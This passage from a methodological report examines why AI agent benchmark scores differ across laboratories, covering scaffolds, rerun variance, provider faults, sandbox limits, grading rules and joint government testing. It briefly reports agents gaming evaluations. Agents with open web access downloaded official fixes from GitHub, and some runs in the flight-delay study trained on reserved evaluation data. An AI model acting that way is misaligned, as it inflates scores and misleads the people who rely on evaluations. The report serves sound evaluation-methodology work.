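The median gap is about 4 points. If the ± values are standard errors, only Gemini 3 Pro's gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. If they are 95% margins, the gaps for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are too. These six pairs are probably the best available guide for a laboratory comparing two mature scaffolds on a strong model, because nobody selected them for the size of their gaps. Models released since June may behave differently.

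A wider choice of scaffolds produces a wider spread. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 that span almost 22 points, with Claude Code last. However, those entries come from version 2.0, which still contained faulty tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points when it moved to the repaired version 2.1, the largest gain among 14 pairings listed in Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*. Some of Claude Code's apparent weakness therefore came from the faulty tasks, though most of the other pairings also gained.

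### How a scaffold changes what a model can do

In the parking-fee task, once the model has found the faulty line, it has to change it. One scaffold may require the model to quote the old text exactly, so a single missing space makes the edit fail. Another may ask for line numbers, which shift after every edit. A third may have the model rewrite the whole file, which is slower and risks damaging other lines. The programmer Can Bölük, whose work Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite, reported a roughly tenfold improvement on coding tasks from changing the editing tool and the way the scaffold presented files. A score can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less, so the model could barely use the original format.

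The choice of tools has a less predictable effect. In the Morph figures, adding a search assistant raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. But the software company Vercel reported that its own agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two, possibly because each extra tool takes up room in the prompt and gives the model another way to choose badly. Both companies were describing their own products.

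Scores on long tasks also depend on how the scaffold shortens the conversation. By default, Terminus 2 has the conversation summarized once fewer than 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) remain free. Buchanan and colleagues noticed that with Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, the summary sometimes came too late to leave room for another turn, so they raised the threshold to about 131,000 tokens for those two models. A laboratory that kept the default would have recorded some failures that had little to do with the models' ability to do the tasks.

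Tool calls often fail, even in successful runs. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one failed call in almost every run on SciCode and CORE-Bench, so it matters whether the scaffold retries, explains the error to the model or carries on. The three scaffolds in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment differed mainly in how much of this kind of help they gave the model. The middle one added retries, shorter tool descriptions and a compressed conversation. The fullest one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to one of the last ten saved states. Kimi K2.6 gained 7 points from the first set of additions and 1.5 from the second, while GLM-5.1 gained 4 and then 9. Each score comes from only 200 attempts, so these differences are too small to show reliably which model needs which kind of help. Each set of additions also combines several changes, so the gains can't be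 attributed to any single feature.

A scaffold's standing prompt can change the test by accident. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research, the task required a blank answer if agents couldn't find the information, while the scaffold required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models then lost points because the grader treated their explanations for not answering as answers. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the official few-shot scaffold for τ-bench, which shows the model worked examples, included examples from the test itself. They had to discard the results of runs that had cost about $1,000. The later τ-bench comparison also included a few-shot scaffold, so the same leak may have affected it if nobody had replaced the examples.

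Some scaffolds need software that the sandbox lacks. The Chinese developer Z.ai found that Claude Code crashed in some Terminal-Bench containers because a standard package for inspecting running processes was missing. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that fixing this and other problems with the containers raised Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, without any change to the scaffold or the model.

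Training a model inside its developer's own scaffold may also raise its score there. The leaderboard pairs loosely fit this idea: five of the six models did better in their developer's scaffold, though the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, did much worse in Google's. But a developer's scaffold can also produce higher scores simply by being faster. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the scaffold, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

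Some scaffold changes don't affect the score. Government institutes that tested the same models found no significant effect from changing prompts or tools.

### Lifting every model or changing their order

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish two patterns in the leaderboard data. In a "rising-tide" change, a new scaffold helps every model. On ScienceAgentBench, a data analysis benchmark, a scaffold that lets models debug their own code made them consistently more accurate than the generalist scaffold did, and also cheaper to run. In a "turbulent" change, some models gain and others lose, as happened on GAIA with a scaffold designed for online research. Across all the benchmarks, the researchers counted about as many turbulent changes as rising-tide ones.

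If a scaffold shifts every model's score by the same amount, two laboratories can correct for it fairly easily by running one reference model in both scaffolds and subtracting the difference from their other results. No single correction works when the shift varies between models. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 42% to 37% in SeeAct but trailed it by 32% to 40% in Browser-Use. A correction based on GPT-5 would take 10 points off every SeeAct score, although Sonnet 4 scored 3 points lower in SeeAct than in Browser-Use. The order also reversed in the newer Terminal-Bench results, where Gemini 3 Pro scored about 4 points higher than its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Terminus 2 and about 4 points lower in Gemini CLI.

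Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after adjusting for the benchmark and the cost of each run. However, more capable models tend to cost more, so adjusting for cost probably removes part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's own. In the original Terminal-Bench paper, Merrill and colleagues concluded instead that the scaffold mattered less than the model on average. Both findings can be true of their own data, because the model's relative importance depends on how different the models are. Replacing a weak model with a strong one will usually matter more than changing the scaffold, but when models score within a few points of each other, changing the scaffold can easily change their ranking.

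### Comparing gaps between benchmarks

Gaps in percentage points shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%. If a scaffold tripled the odds of success, a model at 20% would rise to 43%, a model at 50% to 75%, and a model at 90% to 96%. The scaffold improves the odds equally for all three, but someone reading the percentages would conclude that it hardly matters for the best model. Gundlach and colleagues used log-odds for this reason.

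High scores could therefore partly explain the small gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But GPT-5.5's odds of success in Codex were only about 1.4 times its odds in Terminus 2, equivalent to a gain of 8 points for a model starting at 50%. GPT-5's odds on SWE-bench Verified Mini were about six times as high in SWE-Agent as in the generalist scaffold. The recent gap is smaller in both percentage points and odds, but the benchmarks and scaffolds differ too much to conclude that newer models depend less on their scaffolds.

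*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 points on the data-collection task with the most helpful scaffold. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8, so two laboratories could agree perfectly on that test and learn almost nothing about either model.

Readers also need to know whether both scaffolds had the same resources, but publications seldom report this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* checked 61 published results and found that 69% did not state a token limit, 77% did not state a time limit and 93% did not state a turn limit. Given the Terminal-Bench experiment, a score gap is hard to interpret when the time limit is not stated, because the slower scaffold might have caught up if the agent had been allowed to finish.

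## Differences that remain when the scaffold is the same

### Repeat runs of an unchanged system

Even a single laboratory rarely gets the same score twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into twelve configurations and ran each one ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in all. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the median of 1.5 is an estimate of s_r for one pass through the benchmark.

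At the median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Two laboratories with identical set-ups that each ran the benchmark once would therefore get scores more than 4 points apart about one time in twenty. The researchers calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires about nine runs of each agent if the difference is 2 points, and 36 if it is 1 point.

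Identical prompts can produce different text even when the temperature is set to 0. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most likely. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, but when two are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one that is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a server that processes several requests together may add in a different order when the number of requests changes.

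Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. The standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and above 1.5 in three of the six. Temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0 in the same scaffold, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. A laboratory that chooses temperature 0 to get steadier results may therefore test a noticeably worse agent.

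Each token a model generates depends on all the tokens before it, so one different token can change the rest of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Across the study, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

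Most divergences do not change the outcome, however, because many routes lead to the same result. From the ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in its own training scaffold, the researchers estimate that it would solve 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 47.1% in none. All the variation comes from the remaining 37%. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern when it repeated one configuration five times. Of 32 test items, 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

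Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between reruns of the same system. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and measured how often task outcomes changed between pass and fail. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same system changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did switching the scaffold, while switching the model changed 26%. Overall scores changed less than this because gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

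DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models tested, shows how a single run can mislead. In the first round, on 445 easier tasks, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, and the gap was significant on a standard test. When the two rounds were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Some of the smaller scaffold gaps on public leaderboards may also come from run-to-run variation.

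The newest models may score more consistently from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, but three runs is a small sample, and runs with equal totals may have passed different tasks.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces error only if the errors are independent. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of a search procedure that calls a hosted model, with every random seed the experimenters controlled held fixed. Scores still changed on 23 of 120 tasks, and the strict count of solved tasks ranged from 58 to 64. Part of the variation was a shift of about 1.6 tasks that affected a whole run at once, so averaging repeats within that run could not remove it.

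Comparing agents on a single task can take even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

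When two runs differ only by chance, each succeeds on some tasks that the other fails. These are tasks the agent sometimes solves, and a second pair of runs does not favour the same side on the same tasks. Liu and Han checked this for two models on the hard tasks. Where a pair of scaffolds disagreed in both rounds, the same scaffold succeeded twice on five tasks, and the successful scaffold changed on seven. Where the two models disagreed in both rounds, the same model succeeded twice on 10 of 15 tasks. Nobody seems to have published this check for two laboratories, but it would work the same way, and chance would be a poor explanation if an agent kept solving the same tasks at laboratory A and failing them at laboratory B.

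### Access to the model

Laboratories usually run models on a provider's servers, and several providers may offer the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran five such models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and kept everything else constant. Every model's score varied with the provider.

Some providers returned rate-limit errors, which mean that a customer is sending too many requests. Others sent back empty or unfinished answers, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. When gpt-oss-120B ran on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, the setting for how much the model should reason did not reach Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. These faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because evaluators want to test new models quickly.

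Epoch AI retried a question up to three times if the request failed, and marked it wrong if the retries failed too, so an overloaded provider made a model look weaker. It chose this rule to expose provider faults. For the scores on its own website, it normally makes sure no errors remain. Two laboratories using the same provider but different rules could easily publish different scores.

Most of this evidence comes from questions that need one response, whereas a rollout may need fifty. If 1% of calls fail and the scaffold never retries, about 40% of fifty-call rollouts will have at least one failure (1 − 0.99^50). Retrying helps only if the scaffold recognises the error. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong status codes and empty error messages among the ways a supposedly compatible interface can fail. A scaffold that relies on those codes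 may give up after a brief fault, or pass an error message along as if the model had written it.

Li and colleagues work for a company that measures and routes traffic between providers, so they have an interest in the differences they report. In their data from late 2025, choosing between providers raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average output speed by about 90% over the developer's own service. Under a fixed time limit, a laboratory using the faster service would get nearly twice as much text from the same model.

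Cut-off responses can lower scores even when nothing is wrong with the provider. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger task set. In 34 rollouts, a response reached its length cap and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue; 33 of those rollouts failed. They then ran each of the 73 tasks where this had happened in any first-round rollout twice with each of two caps. Passes rose from 86 out of 146 with the smaller cap to 99 with the larger one. This gain is consistent with cut-offs causing some of the failures, but chance could also explain it (p = 0.076).

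The largest reported effect of model access comes from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer. Its M2 model reasons between tool calls and works best when the scaffold sends that reasoning back with each new request. On τ²-bench, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. The difference was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), MiniMax blames the omission of reasoning on OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which has no way to pass it back. Anthropic's interface can pass it back, but many applications that use it still leave the reasoning out.

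Epoch AI describes the 23 points as a gap between two programming interfaces. The developer reported this gap for its own model, and other models may lose less. But two laboratories running the same scaffold with the same weights could differ by this much because one used the more common interface. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface.

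A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but could not fix the software build, the load or the routing behind each name. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested how stable hosted models are as judges by sending byte-identical requests to rank ten candidates and comparing the rankings. Agreement between requests a day apart was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required in advance.

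Nearly all the instability was already present between requests made on the same day. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 within one day and 0.800 across days. Running the model on a self-hosted server, with software designed to give the same answer regardless of the number of requests, helped only when the server wasn't busy. Under load, disagreement rose 8.4-fold. The tasks involved ranking very close candidates, an unusually hard test, and the results don't show how much an agent's score would change. They do undermine the assumption that a model's name and recorded settings identify what a laboratory tested. An identifier that some providers attach to responses, supposedly to mark the server configuration, did not predict stability either.

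Two laboratories that both report "Claude Code" may not have run the same scaffold, because updates can change it. Liu and Han's runs of Claude Code used releases numbered from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) warns that automatic updates can alter an agent's standing prompt within days, without a visible notice.

Access faults are easiest to find in the raw responses, where they appear as error codes, empty messages, and answers that stop mid-sentence at similar lengths. A silent update is harder to catch, and appears as a jump in score between dates for a system that the laboratory believes it did not change.

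### Memory, time, packages and network access

A task's limits on memory, processor cores and time can be wrong. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, contributors set these limits based on their own resource use. Buchanan and colleagues found that 29% of the 28 tasks they repaired had environment problems, often because the reference solution, the grader or an agent ran into the memory or disk limit. A program that exceeds its memory limit is usually killed, so a correct approach can fail on one machine and succeed on another with slightly more room. Container services such as Docker and Daytona also enforce memory limits differently, so the same limit may have different effects. The repaired tasks allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader need.

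Some laboratories set their own limits on computing resources. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task had 32 processor cores and 48 gigabytes of memory, compared with two cores and eight gigabytes for its other coding benchmarks. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6 came from runs that guaranteed each task its listed resources and let it use up to three times as much. The two developers' scores therefore come from quite different sandboxes.

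There is little controlled evidence on how memory and processors affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found infrastructure settings alone could shift coding scores, and the gain from Z.ai's container repairs is consistent with that finding. In a proper test of time limits, extending the limit closed most of a large gap between two scaffolds.

To set resource limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with far more memory, processing power and time than they expected agents to need, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and responses that exceed the length limit.

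Even with generous limits, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. It also had trouble with the cap on response length, and the maintainers had not enabled the setting that would have raised the cap to 128,000 tokens. A laboratory that enabled it might well report a higher score for Sonnet 5, even with the same time and memory limits.

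Infrastructure problems can prevent a laboratory from running some tasks at all. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models for this reason. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477 tasks, or 70%. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but a laboratory that ran all 500 tasks could still report a different score for the same agent.

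Software that a task depends on can disappear or change. In 12 of the 28 repaired tasks, Buchanan and colleagues found that a package, website or public interface had changed after the benchmark's release, although the task files were identical in both months. The scaffold may also not work properly in the sandbox. *TerminalWorld* (2026) notes that products such as Claude Code must be installed inside each container, which fails on some older or incompatible systems, while Terminus 2 avoids the problem because it needs no installation there. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), several scaffolds started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, and the agents then spent many turns on import errors.

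Too much access inflates scores. In early runs that allowed web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of rollouts. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. With the network blocked, OpenCode could not download the search program it fetches on first use, so they had to install that program beforehand. *Scientific Agents* (2026) used a weaker safeguard, telling agents not to look up external datasets but leaving the internet connection open.

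That study also ran its agents on a service that sometimes reused containers and cleared only the working directory between runs. A later agent could therefore inherit installed packages and cached files, which would save set-up time. The researchers found no sign that any agent had read another's results, but they had not recorded which runs shared a container.

Leftover files can make one task easier than the others. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) gave agents no compiler, so that they could test an attack only by submitting it to a server. However, one of the ten tasks included a folder containing a compiled copy of the program. In 27 of the 36 runs on that task, the agent ran this copy directly and could test its attempts before submitting them. If a second laboratory removed the folder, its version of the task would be harder.

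Operating systems and account names can also affect what an agent does, at least when the instruction leaves choices open. Microsoft ran the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models, and several of the models built their applications with Microsoft's .NET on Windows but with Python or Node.js on Linux. In another test, of which cloud service agents prefer, the user account was called "azureuser" and the agent chose Azure, though Microsoft could not tell whether the name had caused the choice. Microsoft's article describes its experience and does not measure differences in scores, and these details probably matter much less when a fixed set of tests decides the result.

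A sandbox fault tends to affect the same tasks for every model. The most direct check is to run the reference solution in each laboratory's sandbox. If it passes in one and fails in the other, the agent is not the cause. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check to find tasks broken by outside changes, since automated reviewers often disagreed about them. In the logs, exit code 137 usually means that the system killed a process for using too much memory, and repeated import errors point to the wrong environment. Rollouts that succeed unusually quickly are worth checking for downloaded answers.

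### Grading and counting

Two laboratories can score equally good rollouts differently. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a case in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for τ-bench Airline, where agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. Nine models had run in both a scaffold built for the benchmark and the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing bookings, scores were 13 points lower in the generalist scaffold.

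The grader ran on 98% of conversations from the specialised scaffold but only 51% from the generalist one. The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent calls a tool to end it or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The generalist scaffold often sent a last message and quit without either happening, so the leaderboard recorded a zero.

Liu replayed the missing conversations and scored them with the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. The generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, producing a tie. Most of the gain should be interpreted cautiously because it came from lookup tasks, which the rule passes whenever the database is unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. However, the same rule applied to the other scaffold. The generalist's score also rose on tasks that required a change to a booking, from 28% to 33%, and every newly passed conversation contained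 the required change.

The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and now label the generalist results as a lower bound. The finding also casts doubt on some of the scaffold effects in Hardy and colleagues' analysis, which used the same leaderboard. If their data contained the stored zeros, part of the apparent difference between scaffolds on τ-bench Airline came from grading.

Those records have two other faults that matter when investigating a gap. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions by the grader, which replays the correct solution in the same environment. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the full correct sequence. The leaderboard's software had also counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs. This makes its cost comparisons between scaffolds unreliable,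 including the generalist's apparently low cost.

Regrading old rollouts with newer software can introduce errors. When Liu regraded four files from τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the grading program failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It printed warnings but still returned a score. On the airline tasks, revised criteria worked as intended and changed 77 of 800 outcomes, which moved individual models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points. Laboratories that share every rollout but use different grader versions can therefore still report different scores.

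A language model used as a grader adds noise to the scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that grading the same stored rollouts three times gave standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 points for two models. Repeating the whole evaluation gave standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 points. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the grader's contribution was evidently not negligible compared with the agent's. Switching to a different grader can change scores far more. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, applied alternative graders to the same τ-bench records. Scores changed by as much as 16.9 points, and the relative ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed.

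Masters and colleagues also audited 50 widely used software repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped rollouts beside the main score. The researchers split one repository into two entries because it handled failures in two ways. Of the resulting 51 entries, 11 counted serious failures in the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 9 recorded them elsewhere. The researchers also documented 37 differences in reporting rules between codebases. These concern costs and timing as well as success rates, so not all of them would make scores differ.

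Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, passing 54, failing 36 and crashing on 10. From the same records, a laboratory that counts crashes as failures would report a score of 54/100, or 54%, while one that drops them from the denominator would report 54/90, or 60%.

Which figure is better depends on why the rollouts crashed. If the crashes were random, the agent would probably have passed about six of the ten crashed rollouts, and 60% is the better estimate of its success rate. If they happened mainly on long tasks that it would have failed anyway, 54% is closer. When the cause is unknown, the score could have been anywhere from 54% to 64% had every rollout finished. TerminalWorld publishes scores both with and without errors in the denominator, so readers can at least see how much the choice matters.

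The cause of a crash also determines who should bear it. A failed connection says little about the agent, but an agent that starts a program too large for its memory has arguably made a mistake. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) draws this distinction by excluding runs interrupted by provider failures and keeping those where the agent ran out of memory. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, retries connection failures and also retries attempts that run out of time. Current practice differs on most of these events:

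| Event | What happens to the rollout | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model fails | Excluded | *Accelerate Bench* |
| Connection to the model fails | Retried | *V³AST-Bench* |
| Connection to the model fails | Retried up to three times, then a failure | Epoch AI's provider test |
| Infrastructure breaks | Excluded | Liu and Han |
| Infrastructure breaks | Score published with and without it | *TerminalWorld* |
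| Agent runs out of memory | Graded as usual | *Accelerate Bench* |
| Agent runs out of time | Graded as usual, normally a failure | Liu and Han, *TerminalWorld* |
| Agent runs out of time | Retried | *V³AST-Bench* |

How a laboratory handles timeouts can change an agent's score substantially. If an agent passes 50% of its attempts, fails 20% and runs out of time on 30%, a laboratory that counts timeouts as failures reports 50%. One that retries each timed-out attempt once would expect to report 65% (50% + 30% × 50%), if the chances of each outcome are the same on every task and every attempt.

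Published results contain smaller versions of the same problem. Masters and colleagues compared two sets of GPT-4o results on SWE-bench Verified, one from SWE-agent, which submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and one from Agentless, which submitted none for four. The two scores differ by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if only submitted patches are scored. Counting missing patches as failures seems fairer here because producing a patch is the agent's job, except where the sandbox prevented the agent from doing so.

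Laboratories also have to decide how to treat runs in which the agent breaks the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs trained on data reserved for evaluation or used other forbidden information, and these runs included the seven highest scores. Excluding all 10 lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread between pairing averages. Careful checking therefore matters much more for a laboratory that reports its best run than for one that reports the average.

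Grading differences are the easiest to confirm, because nobody has to run the agent again. Each laboratory can grade the other's stored rollouts, and if the gap depends on who graded the rollouts rather than who produced them, grading is the cause. Liu recommends publishing every score with the fraction of rollouts that reached the grader. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would probably not have concluded that the generalist scaffold was worse.

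## What happened when government institutes tested the same models

Most of the differences described so far come from single teams that changed one thing at a time, or from scores that unrelated teams published separately. Since 2024, members of an international network of government AI safety institutes have come closer to a ring trial by running joint exercises in which more than one institute tested the same models. Those models are now old, and their scores don't indicate how current systems would perform, but the exercises show how much competent teams' results can differ and how the teams looked for the reasons.

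### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model only answered questions, so the institutes had no scaffolds or sandboxes to disagree about. Their experts met weekly, recorded their settings and used two evaluation packages, Moonshot and Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results for the two benchmarks that all three institutes ran:

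| | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 94.8% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 96.4% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Standard deviation between institutes | 3.4 points | 0.9 points | 4.7 points | |

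GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much reasoning they allowed. The network does not describe the individual failures, but cut-off responses and overly strict answer matching also distorted some of the agent scores discussed earlier.

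The standard deviations in the table are calculated from the published scores, using one less than the number of institutes as the divisor. The first three GSM8K results have a mean of 93.7 and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With Singapore's corrected score, the standard deviation falls to 0.9, so debugging removed about three quarters of the spread. However, this is a rough estimate because it comes from only three results. If institutes' scores follow a normal distribution, it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5.

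The larger figure is the better guide for someone comparing two published scores, because the institutes got it when each relied on its own software. They reached 0.9 only after reading one another's code. They also had a visible gap between their results to investigate, and a mistake shared by all three would not have produced one.

The institutes deliberately chose their prompts differently for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The test is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The US institute spent extra time improving its prompt and measured a score 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's.

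The GSM8K gap was an error because the institutes were trying to measure the same thing and some of their software misread correct answers. Fixing the software changed the score without changing what the test measured. Each of the three SQuAD2.0 scores is a fair result for its own prompt, and forcing them to agree would have meant giving up the comparison the institutes wanted to make. The SQuAD2.0 gap would become an error only if someone quoted one of those scores as the model's general reading ability.

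The SQuAD2.0 results can't show which prompt choice mattered most. The US and UK prompts differed in both their reasoning and their instructions, and different teams ran them. The network's later agent exercise had a similar problem.

### The 2025 agent exercise

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network then tested agents in an exercise with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. It published its findings in July 2025 in *International joint testing exercise*, a blog post by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

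Singapore ran the main tests for the fraud and leakage part, while other institutes translated tasks and graded the results, so this part does not compare runs from different laboratories. The Canadian contribution gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French contribution gives it as 60%, apparently for the same runs. The report does not explain the difference, but different counting rules could. With 156 tasks, 89 passes would give 57.1%, and leaving out eight tasks that nobody could classify would raise it to 60.1%.

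In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. The tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. Cybench has 40 such tasks at a professional level, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The institutes agreed on a baseline and then varied one setting at a time:

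| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers estimated from the results |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million; other limits simulated |
| Prompt | Standard | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning |
| Tools | Bash and Python | Without Bash; without Python |

The prompt variations ran at a temperature of 1.0, so the institutes compared them with a separate baseline at that temperature.

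The researchers used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK institute, to analyse the results together. They tried several statistical models and chose a hierarchical beta-binomial one. A binomial model treats the number of successes in ten attempts like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, and a beta-binomial model allows the results to vary more than coin tosses would. Because the chosen model was hierarchical, it gave each task its own difficulty but used results on other tasks in the same benchmark to help estimate that difficulty. It also included effects for the AI model tested, token limit, tools, prompt and temperature, and allowed temperature to affect Models E and F differently.

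The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Model E tended to do better than Model F, although their intervals overlapped slightly. Neither the prompts nor the removal of a single tool had a significant effect.

These null results do not rule out a prompt effect. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with its least successful prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with its own. Cybench scores changed much less, perhaps because both models succeeded in only about a tenth of attempts there to begin with. The statistical model estimated a single prompt effect across both benchmarks and both models, so it could easily miss a moderate effect confined to Intercode. Seah and colleagues also warn that their intervals are wide.

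Removing the Python tool was also a mild change, because Python remained installed in the sandbox and the agents soon learned to run it from the command line. Their scores fell only slightly, but their token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Two laboratories that gave agents different tools could therefore report similar scores but very different token use.

Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly repeated itself, and Model F often stopped long before reaching the limit. UK AISI cautions that more capable models may make better use of a higher limit, and the more recent Terminal-Bench experiment with longer time limits supports this.

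Repeated attempts at the same task often gave different outcomes, as in Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns. Over ten attempts at each Intercode task, Model E passed at least once and failed at least once on 49% of tasks, and Model F did so on 57%.

### Which model suffered from higher temperature

Temperature was the only setting that had a significant effect, but the blog post and the full report give conflicting accounts of that effect. According to the post, Model F became less accurate as temperature rose, while Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues repeat this sentence in their summary of findings, but their detailed results show the opposite.

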